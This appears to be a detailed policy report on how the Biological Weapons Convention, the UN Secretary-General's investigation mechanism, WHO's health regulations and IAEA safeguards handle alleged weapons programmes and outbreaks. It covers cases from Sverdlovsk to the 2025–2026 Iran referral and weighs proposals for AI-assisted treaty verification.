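On the last day of the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. The group has not met to negotiate since, but its mandate still formally exists.

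### Consultation under Article V

Article V commits members to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem with the Convention. They can do this privately. Since 1991 any member has also been able to request a formal meeting of all members, to take place within 60 days.

Private consultation failed in the most serious known case. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and kept to this story for over a decade. The United States never formally complained to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

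Members have called a formal meeting only twice. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing crop-eating insects from an aircraft the year before. The United States said the plane had only let out smoke to signal its position. The British chairman reported that December that no definite conclusion was possible, because the question was technically complex and so much time had passed. Russia called the second meeting in 2022.

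### Russia's complaint of 2022

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had paid for work at these laboratories since 2005, through a programme that grew out of efforts to secure Soviet weapons material. The United States and Ukraine said the laboratories belonged to Ukraine and monitored human and animal diseases.

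Russia requested a formal meeting on 29 June 2022. It opened on 26 August, 58 days later, and most of the discussion took place in private from 5 to 9 September. Russia presented documents and questions, and the United States and Ukraine responded. Russia rejected their answers, and the members could not agree on a conclusion.

On 24 October Russia took the matter to the Security Council under Article VI, which lets any member that finds another in breach lodge a complaint with all possible evidence. If the Council opens an investigation, every member of the Convention must cooperate. But Article VI does not oblige the Council to investigate, and it sets no deadline and provides no inspectors. Russia's complaint remains the only one made under this article.

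Russia proposed a commission of all 15 Council members, which would report by 30 November. UN disarmament officials told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and that they had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate one. On 2 November China and Russia voted for Russia's draft resolution, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained. The draft failed because it was seven votes short of the nine it needed, so the three votes against did not count as vetoes.

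By then 18 weeks had passed since Russia's first request, and no international inspector had visited a laboratory. The case is a poor guide to how the Council would treat a well-supported complaint, because few governments found Russia's evidence convincing and the proposed commission would have put the accuser and one of the accused in charge of the investigation. But even a stronger complaint would lack inspectors, because the Convention has none of its own. This also hurts innocent states. The United States and Ukraine could deny the charge, but the Convention had no inspectors who could clear them.

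### Must an accused permanent member abstain?

Some lawyers and governments argue that a permanent member accused of breaking the Convention has no right to veto an investigation. They rely on Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, under which a party to a dispute "shall abstain" from voting on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes. That chapter includes Article 34, which gives the Security Council its power to investigate disputes. When one state accuses another of breaking a treaty and the other denies it, that looks very much like a dispute.

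The argument matters more for the Convention than for most treaties because its Article VI already obliges members to cooperate with an investigation that the Security Council starts. An investigation under Chapter VI of the UN Charter could therefore carry a legal duty to cooperate without an enforcement vote, which the accused could veto.

Permanent members followed this rule in some early cases. In 1947 the United Kingdom took no part in Council votes on its dispute with Albania over mines in the Corfu Channel. But permanent members have largely ignored the rule since the 1960s. An accused member can argue that the matter is a "situation" and not a dispute, or that the draft resolution belongs under another chapter of the UN Charter. The Council would have to settle that argument itself, and states cannot routinely appeal to a court.

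Even if the members accepted the rule, its effect would be limited. It would not cover sanctions or force, and an accused state's allies could still vote. In 2022 Russia, as the complainant, would also have been a party to the dispute. If Russia and the United States had both abstained, the draft would have had one vote in favour and two against, both from permanent members.

### The working group and its December deadline

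The members took up verification again at their review conference in late 2022, soon after the vote on Russia's complaint. They set up a working group to propose ways of strengthening the Convention, including possible binding measures. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block its report. The conference gave it 15 days of meetings a year until the end of 2026 and urged it to finish by the end of 2025.

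Delegates missed the earlier date. When the December 2025 session closed, they had only reached page 21 of a 29-page draft (CBW Events, 2025). The members' annual meeting the following week was meant to act on the result, but it opened and closed on the same day after Russia raised procedural objections (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025).

The conference had asked for recommendations on two new mechanisms. One would review scientific developments and advise members on them, which would help when AI and biotechnology change faster than a conference held every five years can follow. In August 2026 delegates agreed that this mechanism would report annually, but they had not decided what should happen if an expert conceals a conflict of interest.

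The other mechanism would help members with training, equipment and money for peaceful biology. Delegates have disagreed about who may pay into its fund. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the United States opposed money from donors that are not states parties, such as the European Union. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. Delegates have written the decisions on the two mechanisms to match because some governments care mainly about one and some about the other.

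The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, recommends that a second working group develop a verification system. That group would consider inspections, remote analysis, compulsory declarations, ways to investigate allegations quickly and perhaps a permanent organisation. It too would work by consensus, and it would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. The draft would also expand the support unit from four people to seven.

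Delegates made some progress on these paragraphs in August 2026. The United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding". On the last day, the Dutch diplomat leading the talks proposed that the new group discuss three subjects from Article I, and nobody objected, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. The subjects were prohibited activities, agents and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery.

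By the end of that session, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text by word count in formal or informal talks, according to the support unit's figures in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The report may be further from completion than that percentage suggests, because the remaining text concerned some of the hardest subjects, including trade restrictions, the use of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting. All the agreements were provisional and would lapse if the whole report failed. On the first day of the session, delegates had reopened several paragraphs they had already accepted informally.

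Russia and Iran had raised the most objections in recent sessions. Their ministers met a week before the August session and promised to cooperate more closely in several forums, including this one. But the divisions varied by issue. The United States alone opposed wording on how to choose scientific experts, and at one point it and Iran both asked for more time on the same text. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, singled out controls on transfers as a subject that still deeply divided members.

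The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reported that António Guterres told delegates by video that biological weapons could cause a catastrophe from which the world might never recover. He also complained that the Convention had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

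The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie thinks that without one, many governments would be unwilling to pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum might work better, and Guthrie regards the Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice. Because that treaty bans only use, it could be used to investigate attacks, but it would be less suited to finding a weapon before anyone uses it.

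### The American proposal for an AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised diplomats, because the United States had resisted verification talks for most of the time since 2001. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, quickly endorsed the idea, according to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the Convention's members to worry less about the proposal's details and make use of the political opening.

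The United States gave few details after the speech. A month later, it spoke of a "suite" of modern tools for enforcing, verifying and implementing the treaty (United States, 2025), which suggests several aids rather than a single system. It submitted no paper to the working group in December, but held a lunchtime event in Geneva on the 15th. *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (United States, 2025), the flyer for the event, listed "What exactly is AI?" as one of the questions for discussion.

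At the event, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said that AI could help governments complete their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and trace incidents, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the chemical and biological disarmament blog The Trench, notes that he turned to verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. The speakers avoided a question about how to show that an AI system was good enough for the job. The United States and Germany held another event in August 2026. UNODA's programme describes it as covering practical near-term uses, and others that would have to wait for more mature models and easier access to the necessary data. Neither event settled who would run a verification system, what information it would receive or what would happen after it raised an alarm.

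The Georgetown Security Studies Review article suggests comparing a state's declarations with its laws, budgets, purchasing notices, patents, scientific papers and public health reports. Software could translate these and look for contradictions or sudden changes. For example, a laboratory might stop publishing in a field, or begin buying equipment for work with highly infectious microbes. A human analyst would review each flag, and the state concerned would get the reasons and a chance to reply in writing. If doubts remained, members could take them up under Article V. The article proposes a voluntary one-year trial.

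This kind of comparison has a good precedent. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors learned from suppliers' records that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. Iraq could not explain where the material had gone, which helped lead to its admission of July 1995. An AI system might find such a mismatch much sooner. But Resolution 687 also let the inspectors visit sites, question scientists and demand documents, and Iraq could have ignored their questions if they had lacked those powers.

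Today's models can easily read 113 declarations in many languages, but they cannot compare information that nobody has supplied. A system restricted to public material would have only the 39 open declarations, and it would probably raise more questions about open, well-documented countries than about secretive ones. A state could try to mislead it by publishing false papers or filing a plausible declaration. A man working in a private room in country A would not appear in any declaration, although an unusual order might reveal him.

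Even a correct alarm would usually leave the purpose of the work uncertain, because a sharp rise in purchases could mean a new vaccine project or a weapon. To tell which, someone would normally have to visit the site, take samples, read the laboratory's records and talk to its staff. Neither an AI system nor the Convention as it stands can authorize such an inspection. An AI system could help inspectors choose a site and prepare their questions, but they would still need the consent of the state where the site is located or an order from the Security Council.

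### Can anyone verify a ban on biological weapons?

Sceptics argue that biology is much harder to inspect than nuclear technology. Nuclear inspectors can count and weigh uranium and plutonium, which are rare and difficult to make. Microbes occur in nature and multiply, so a laboratory that has very few today could have far more in a month. The equipment is also common in hospitals, universities and breweries, and staff can clean it before inspectors arrive.

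Defence research makes the problem worse, because scientists may study a weapon to protect people from it. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment. The factory made only harmless microbes and was meant to test whether intelligence agencies could detect such a place. American officials considered the project defensive and lawful, but they would surely have judged the same building more harshly if they had found it in Iraq.

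James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis is sceptical of diplomacy here more generally. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), he says that calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons are disconnected from reality.

Supporters of verification say that the sceptics demand too much. A military programme needs specialists, production, testing, storage and a way to deliver the agent, and each of these leaves traces. Inspectors might miss one trace but notice that several don't fit the official explanation. A government that expects inspectors must also hide more and involve fewer people, which makes a programme slower and less useful. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, welcomes the renewed interest in verification, including the use of AI for it, as a chance to modernise the treaty, but adds that states must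 pursue it in ways that strengthen confidence and cooperation.

The record gives each side some support. In January 1991 British and American experts visited several Soviet laboratories that their hosts described as peaceful. What they saw convinced them that the Soviet Union had a large weapons programme, which their hosts denied. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on further visits in 1992, but these ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories to visitors. In Iraq, the government said its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. Inspectors were suspicious when they first visited in 1991, but needed four years to establish that the plant had produced biological agents. They destroyed the plant in 1996.

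These cases suggest that skilled visitors with enough access and time can recognise a large state programme, even one disguised as civilian work. They are much weaker evidence that visitors can certify that a country has no weapons. They are also weak evidence about small groups, because both programmes employed many people at large sites. A treaty inspectorate that visited declared laboratories in country A would probably never come near the man with the pathogen. Finding him is a job for A's police, and Article IV already obliges A to use them for it.

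## Investigating a suspected attack or an unusual outbreak

If police in country A never find the man with the pathogen, the first sign of an attack may be patients arriving at a hospital in country D. Their doctors will not know at first whether they are seeing an attack, a laboratory accident or a natural outbreak. D can turn to the UN Secretary-General, who can send experts to find out whether someone used a biological weapon, and to the World Health Organization (WHO), a UN agency that can ask A for information about the outbreak. A has a legal duty to provide that information.

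### How the Secretary-General came to investigate attacks

Around 1980, refugees from Laos and Cambodia described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that made people ill. The United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins, and they denied it. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate, but his experts could not get into the countries where the attacks had supposedly happened. They interviewed refugees in Thailand and Pakistan instead, and reported in 1982 that they could neither prove the charge nor dismiss it. Other scientists later found that samples of the "yellow rain" consisted largely of pollen from bee droppings.

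The next investigations went better because the country making the accusation could let the experts in. In March 1984, during the Iran-Iraq War, Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent four specialists to Iran, where they found evidence of mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. Two years later another team concluded that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons. The Security Council condemned their use, but Iraq kept using them.

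On 30 November 1987, the General Assembly gave the Secretary-General a lasting mandate to investigate suspected chemical and biological attacks, and the Security Council backed it on 26 August 1988 (UNODA, *Key Documents for the Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use*). Any UN member can report a suspected attack, including one in another country. The Secretary-General can review the evidence before deciding whether to send a team (Smidovich, 2021, *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use*). The Security Council does not vote on the decision, so no permanent member can veto it.

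The mechanism has no inspectors of its own, so the UN disarmament office keeps a roster of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated, and calls on them when the Secretary-General needs a team. The team can visit the site, take samples, examine patients and interview witnesses. The Secretary-General then reports the results to every UN member.

Since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has handled most allegations about chemical weapons, but not those involving countries outside its treaty. The UN Secretary-General's mechanism is the only international means of investigating alleged use of biological weapons, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. Every investigation under the mechanism since 1987 has concerned chemical weapons, so nobody knows how well it would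 handle a biological attack.

A company or an AI system cannot start an investigation. The disarmament office publishes an email address for the mechanism, but the formal report has to come from a government.

### Why preparations fall outside the mechanism

The mandate rests on the Geneva Protocol and customary law, which prohibit the use of these weapons. If D learned that the man in A was growing a pathogen but had not released it, the Secretary-General could not use the mechanism to investigate, however good the evidence. D would have to go to A's police or raise the matter under the Biological Weapons Convention. The mandate would also be hard to apply to an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk in 1979, where anthrax escaped but nobody used it as a weapon. Because of this limit, governments do not have to accept visits to working laboratories under the mechanism, a prospect that helped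 defeat the Convention's inspection protocol.

Neither the 1987 nor the 1988 resolution obliges a country to admit the investigators. D could invite them to its own hospitals, as Iran did. The investigators could establish what had made the patients ill and perhaps whether the microbe had features that are unusual in nature. They would need samples or records from A to connect the microbe to the man's laboratory, and A could refuse to provide them.

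### The 2013 mission to Syria

The best-known test of the mechanism began on 20 March 2013, during the Syrian civil war, when Syria's government asked Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon to investigate an attack the day before at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. The government blamed rebels for the attack. Ban agreed on 21 March. The same day, France and the United Kingdom asked him to investigate other incidents in which they suspected government forces. Within a week he had chosen a Swedish scientist, Åke Sellström, to lead the team.

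Members of the team then waited in Cyprus while the UN and Syria argued over where they could go. Syria wanted them to visit only Khan al-Assal. The two sides agreed on three sites at the end of July, and the team reached Damascus on 18 August, 151 days after Syria's request.

Three days later, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of the city. Syria agreed on 25 August to let the team go there. Snipers fired at the team's vehicles the next day, but it still collected samples over three days of visits. Four European laboratories tested the samples. On 16 September, 26 days after the attack, Ban gave the Security Council a report that found "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets containing sarin had been used.

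The final report, issued on 12 December, confirmed the Ghouta attack and found that chemical weapons had probably been used in four other places, including Khan al-Assal, the subject of Syria's original request. Fighting had kept the team from ever reaching Khan al-Assal, so the finding there was weaker, and it came almost nine months after the request. The Ghouta finding had taken less than four weeks, mainly because the team was already in Damascus. UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* records that Ban then called for a review of the lessons for future investigations.

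Ban had told the team to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who. The 1987 resolution did not require this limit, and the 1986 team had named Iraq. The report did give the likely flight paths of two rockets. Some outside analysts traced them to a government base, but others disputed this. The OPCW's attribution team now has the job of naming those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

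The mission's effect on events is hard to judge. On 27 September the Security Council ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons, but the United States and Russia had already agreed on the plan on 14 September, two days before the report came out, while the United States was threatening air strikes.

A biological attack would probably be harder to investigate. Sarin makes people collapse within minutes, close to where the rocket landed, whereas an infection may take days to appear, by which time the patients may have travelled. Investigators must also rule out a natural cause. In 1984 members of a religious sect contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. American health officials had full access throughout, but at first they thought restaurant workers had probably spread the bacteria by accident. The attack was discovered about a year later,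 when the sect's leader accused some of his followers and police found a matching strain in its laboratory.

### The call to revise the guidelines

The Secretary-General's investigators work under guidelines that UN experts wrote in 1989 and the General Assembly endorsed in 1990. On 20 October 2026 Russia and 17 other states called on António Guterres "to organize a review of the existing rules and procedures of the mechanism". The signatories include China, Iran, Belarus and Algeria, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). They argued that science had advanced and new threats had appeared, such as chemical and biological terrorism. According to 闫 (2026), in *中俄等18国发表联合声明*, they also said the guidelines had not changed since 1990 except for some technical appendices, which experts revised in 2007.

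All of the signatories except Algeria had made almost the same appeal a year earlier. Russia and 16 other states' *Joint Statement In Support of the Efforts to Strengthen the United Nations* (2025) sets out their legal argument. Under the guidelines, the Secretary-General should review the procedures periodically with help from expert consultants, consider changes members propose, and submit revisions to the General Assembly if it asks for them. The 2025 statement proposed no new wording. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also supported improving the guidelines that month and linked the work to UN80, the Secretary-General's programme for reforming the UN.

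The mechanism's Western supporters put more weight on protecting its independence. France cited that independence when it gave the mechanism its full support in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2023 (United Nations, 2023). The European Union adopted a decision to support the mechanism in 2020, according to a progress report by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Supporters have generally preferred to train experts, test laboratories and update the technical appendices without changing the main rules. In 2020 the committee voted down a Russian draft resolution that critics saw as an attempt to give the Security Council more control over the mechanism.

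The signatories have a fair case on the science, since the guidelines predate cheap genetic sequencing. China has also done some of the practical work, nominating experts and laboratories and leading tests of laboratories' skills in 2022 and 2024, 闫 reports. But a review of technical methods could spread to the rules that keep investigations free of the veto. Under those rules, any member can report an attack, and the Secretary-General alone decides whether to investigate. If a new rule required the Security Council's approval, Russia could veto an investigation of itself or an ally.

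The guidelines may matter more if the talks on the Biological Weapons Convention fail and governments turn to the Geneva Protocol instead. Guthrie writes for CBW Events that one advantage of using the Protocol is that it has no counterpart to the Convention's Article X on peaceful cooperation, so governments would not have to balance two mechanisms against each other.

### How WHO learns of an outbreak

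WHO can start looking into an outbreak even if no one has alleged an attack. Its powers come from the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country. In its final years, the previous version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and it relied on governments to report their own cases. In late 2002 a new disease, SARS, began spreading in southern China, and WHO picked up rumours of it by email and on the internet before China gave a proper account. Governments rewrote the Regulations in 2005, and the new version took effect in June 2007.

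Each country must now be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours. Officials consider whether:

- its effect on public health is serious;
- it is unusual or unexpected;
- it is likely to spread across borders;
- it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Countries must always notify WHO of a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. Article 7 requires a country with evidence of an unusual event to share the relevant health information "irrespective of origin or source", which covers deliberate releases without mentioning them.

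Article 9 allows WHO to consider reports from other sources and does not restrict who can send them, so a nurse, a newspaper, an AI company or an AI system could send one. WHO also scans news and social media for signs of outbreaks, and it has long said that most first reports come from informal sources. Article 9 also requires D to tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, if it finds infected travellers who have arrived from A.

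Under Article 9, WHO must consult the country concerned and try to verify a private sender's report before acting on it, so a warning about A will reach A's government. WHO can keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified". These conditions could endanger a scientist who reports a secret weapons programme from inside A, and could alert the people running the programme.

WHO may be able to consider a warning before anyone is ill, because the Regulations define an event to include "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". A theft of dangerous samples could fit that definition. But WHO has no power to search for the stolen samples, and a suspicious conversation with an AI system would give WHO's disease specialists little to assess.

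### Twenty-four hours to reply

When WHO decides that a report needs checking, Article 10 requires it to ask the country for verification. Within 24 hours, the country must reply, or at least acknowledge the request, and provide whatever health information it has. If the event could become an international emergency, WHO must offer to help assess it.

WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak, for example, through an unofficial route. On 31 December 2019 its staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority, and its scanning system picked up a report of the same cases. WHO asked China for information on 1 January. China replied on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow, and described 44 patients. WHO mentioned the outbreak publicly on 4 January and published details the next day. Chinese laboratories had already begun to decode the virus's genome, but it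 became public only on 11 January, which shows that a country can reply close to the deadline and still withhold the information others most need.

### If the government refuses

If a government turns down WHO's offer of help, WHO can share what it knows with other countries if the risk is large enough, after taking the government's views into account. It has less freedom to tell the public. When WHO gives governments information from official channels, it may also publish that information if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account.

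In September 2019 WHO heard unofficially that a woman in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, had died of suspected Ebola. Tanzania said it had no Ebola cases but did not share its test results or send samples abroad for confirmation. On 21 September, 11 days after learning of the death, WHO publicly described the suspected cases and the missing information. In January 2025 WHO reported suspected cases of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, in north-western Tanzania. The health minister said the tests were negative, but the president confirmed a case six days after WHO's report. The publicity may have helped bring about that confirmation, though Tanzania was also doing more tests. In 2019 WHO's public statement gave other countries a warning, but it did not establish what the woman had died of.

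WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency over the affected country's objection, after consulting that country and a committee of experts. The declaration comes with recommendations, which no country has to follow. The Regulations contain no fines or other penalties, and WHO cannot send a team into a country without its consent. Governments also have a reason to keep quiet about an outbreak, because others may close their borders to travellers and goods as soon as they hear of it.

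WHO studies where diseases come from but does not assign blame for outbreaks, and its studies also depend on governments' cooperation. Its advisory group on the origins of COVID-19 reported in June 2025 that the available evidence leaned towards spread from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided information the group had asked for, including details of work and safety conditions at laboratories in Wuhan.

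The argument for WHO's restraint is that a ministry will be slower to call its doctors if it thinks they are collecting evidence against it, and patients may die during the delay. Some critics see the restraint as weakness. WHO still lends expertise to the UN Secretary-General's investigators under a 2011 agreement, and its staff took part in the Syria mission. The Secretary-General takes responsibility for the findings, which partly separates WHO from any accusation.

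### The 2025 amendments and the American withdrawal

Governments amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely or likely to do so, threatens to overwhelm health systems and needs a coordinated international response. They also required each country to name an authority to oversee how it carries out the Regulations, and set up a committee of governments to help with this.

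The amendments did not give WHO a right of entry. In 2022 the United States had proposed letting WHO act on unofficial reports without first consulting the country concerned. It had also proposed giving a country 48 hours to accept WHO's help, after which WHO would have to share its information with other governments if the risk justified it. Governments did not adopt either proposal.

President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO in January 2025, and that July the government rejected the amendments to the Regulations, saying that they threatened American sovereignty. It declared the withdrawal complete on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. Countries outside WHO can join the Regulations separately, but it is unclear whether the United States still has duties under the version before the amendments. WHO can still receive reports about an outbreak there and ask American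 officials about it, but it has a weaker legal claim to an answer within 24 hours. It also has fewer people to ask the questions, because the United States had been its largest donor and WHO planned to cut more than a fifth of its staff by mid-2026.

### One outbreak, two channels

| Step | Secretary-General's mechanism | WHO under the Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Who may send information | Any UN member state | Anyone; governments have a duty to report certain events |
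| What must follow | The Secretary-General considers the report and decides whether to investigate | WHO assesses the reports it takes up and asks the country to verify them |
| How fast | No binding deadline for access; the team needed 151 days to enter Syria | 24 hours for a first reply |
| If the state says no | The team cannot enter, but can work in any country that invites it | WHO can warn other countries and declare an emergency |
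| What the findings cover | Whether someone used a weapon, and sometimes who | The danger to health and how to control it |

When the first patients fall ill in country D, its health ministry can contact WHO the same day without accusing anybody. WHO can put questions to country A by the next day, and other countries can start looking for similar cases. If D's laboratories then find signs of a deliberate release, its government can ask the UN Secretary-General to send a team to investigate, and can give the team access to patients and samples. The team could do this work even if A refused to cooperate.

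WHO staff who suspected an attack could share their concerns with UN colleagues, but the second channel would still need a report from a member state. A small country might hesitate to send one if it suspected a powerful neighbour or feared that talk of a biological attack would cause panic before anyone had proof.

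## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspection, then referral

The UN Secretary-General's experts can start work only after someone reports an attack, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna visit reactors and uranium plants all year round, whether or not anyone suspects a violation. If a country breaks its commitments, the agency's Board of Governors can report it to the Security Council. The agency has no role in biology, so it could not investigate the man with the pathogen in country A. But it has the inspectors and the organisation that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks, and several proposals for an international AI body use it as a model.

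### What the inspectors can check

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bans all but five of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The members under this ban must accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting the agency uses to check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The five exceptions are the permanent members of the Security Council, and they let the agency inspect only facilities they choose to offer. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspections at only some of their sites.

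Every other member signs a safeguards agreement with the agency. The government must declare all its stocks of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a report for the US Congress. Inspectors compare the country's records with its declarations, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They aim to notice missing material soon enough for other countries to react, so they check highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, every month.

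The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for the material under safeguards. In practice, a government can reject individual inspectors. Iran rejected two in 2025 because they had taken some pages describing a uranium plant back to Vienna. The agency had returned the pages and considered the rejection unjustified.

Accounting for declared material does not reveal a plant that a government never declared. Iraq passed its inspections in the 1980s while secretly working on a bomb, partly at a site the inspectors regularly visited. In response, the Board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Countries can choose whether to accept it. Iran applied it voluntarily from December 2003 to February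 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021.

### Tips from rivals, exiles and anyone else

The agency can also use information from outsiders. Under its Statute, members should share whatever information they think would help, and its analysts in Vienna study satellite images, trade data and scientific papers. A private person or company can write to the agency, but the agency has no duty to follow up.

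Two of the most important tips about Iran came from its opponents. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group said at a press conference that Iran had undeclared nuclear facilities, and some of its claims proved accurate. In September 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran was keeping nuclear material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran. Inspectors took samples there early the next year and found particles of processed uranium.

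A rival's tip may be false, and Iran has disputed the authenticity of some of the evidence against it. But the agency can test a tip by taking its own samples, and the case then no longer depends on trusting the informant. If an AI company sent it evidence of a hidden uranium plant, the agency could check it against satellite images, question the government and ask to visit. The four officials who support the Biological Weapons Convention can do none of this. Iran remains wary of informants, and in November 2026 it complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

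### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the Statute sets out what happens when inspectors find a breach:

1. The inspectors report it to the agency's director general, who must pass the report to the Board.
2. The Board, which has 35 member countries, decides whether the country has failed to comply. It needs a simple majority of those voting, and nobody has a veto.
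3. The Board calls on the country to put the matter right "forthwith".
4. The Board reports the breach to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
5. If the country does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can penalise it.

*Exposing nuclear non-compliance* notes that the later steps can also happen at the same time. The Statute sets no deadline for the report to the Council, and the Board normally meets only about once a quarter, though it can call special sessions.

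Neither the Statute nor the NPT defines non-compliance. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, argues that this gives the Board room to deal with unusual cases but also leads people to misread its findings. The agency has to look for signs that a country may have diverted material, but does not have to prove that the country is building a bomb. Alvira also distinguishes the inspectors' technical work from the Board's decision, which governments make and which can be political.

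The Board's own penalties are mild. It can reduce or suspend a country's nuclear assistance through the agency and ask for the return of material and equipment. It can also recommend that the agency's full membership suspend the country's rights, which takes a two-thirds vote. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat observe that the specific sanctions in the safeguards system all concern nuclear matters. These sanctions cannot restrict a country's oil exports or its banks. On 10 June 1994 the Board suspended most technical aid to North Korea, and three days later North Korea left the agency.

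### Iran: 454 days from finding to referral

The warehouse at Turquzabad was one of several places where the agency suspected undeclared nuclear work, most of it from the early 2000s or before. Inspectors spent six years asking Iran to explain the uranium traces they had found. On 12 June 2025 the Board decided, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure to cooperate amounted to non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. The Board put off reporting this to the Security Council to give Iran more time.

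Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. By 24 June the attacks had hit seven facilities that contained nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency stopped its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

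On 30 July the agency reminded Iran that the monthly check on its highly enriched uranium was overdue. In August Iran proposed a new arrangement under which it would consider visits to undamaged sites case by case and negotiate later about the bombed ones. The agency replied that Iran could not suspend its existing agreement under any circumstances. The two sides agreed on a procedure in Cairo in September, but Iran abandoned it in November after the Board passed another critical resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and almost all the remaining inspections stopped.

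In June 2026 the Board adopted a further resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, but again put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Over the next three months Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility. On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight countries abstaining. To make the referral, the Board asked the director general, Rafael Grossi, to send the new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report to the Security Council and the General Assembly, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

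The IAEA found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, before the bombing of Iranian sites, over uranium traces at undeclared sites (Al-Monitor, 2026). It referred Iran to the UN Security Council 454 days later. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites. But that month's resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), only recalls the finding of 12 June 2025, and Reuters gives the same date in The Express Tribune (2026).

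### The dispute over the referral

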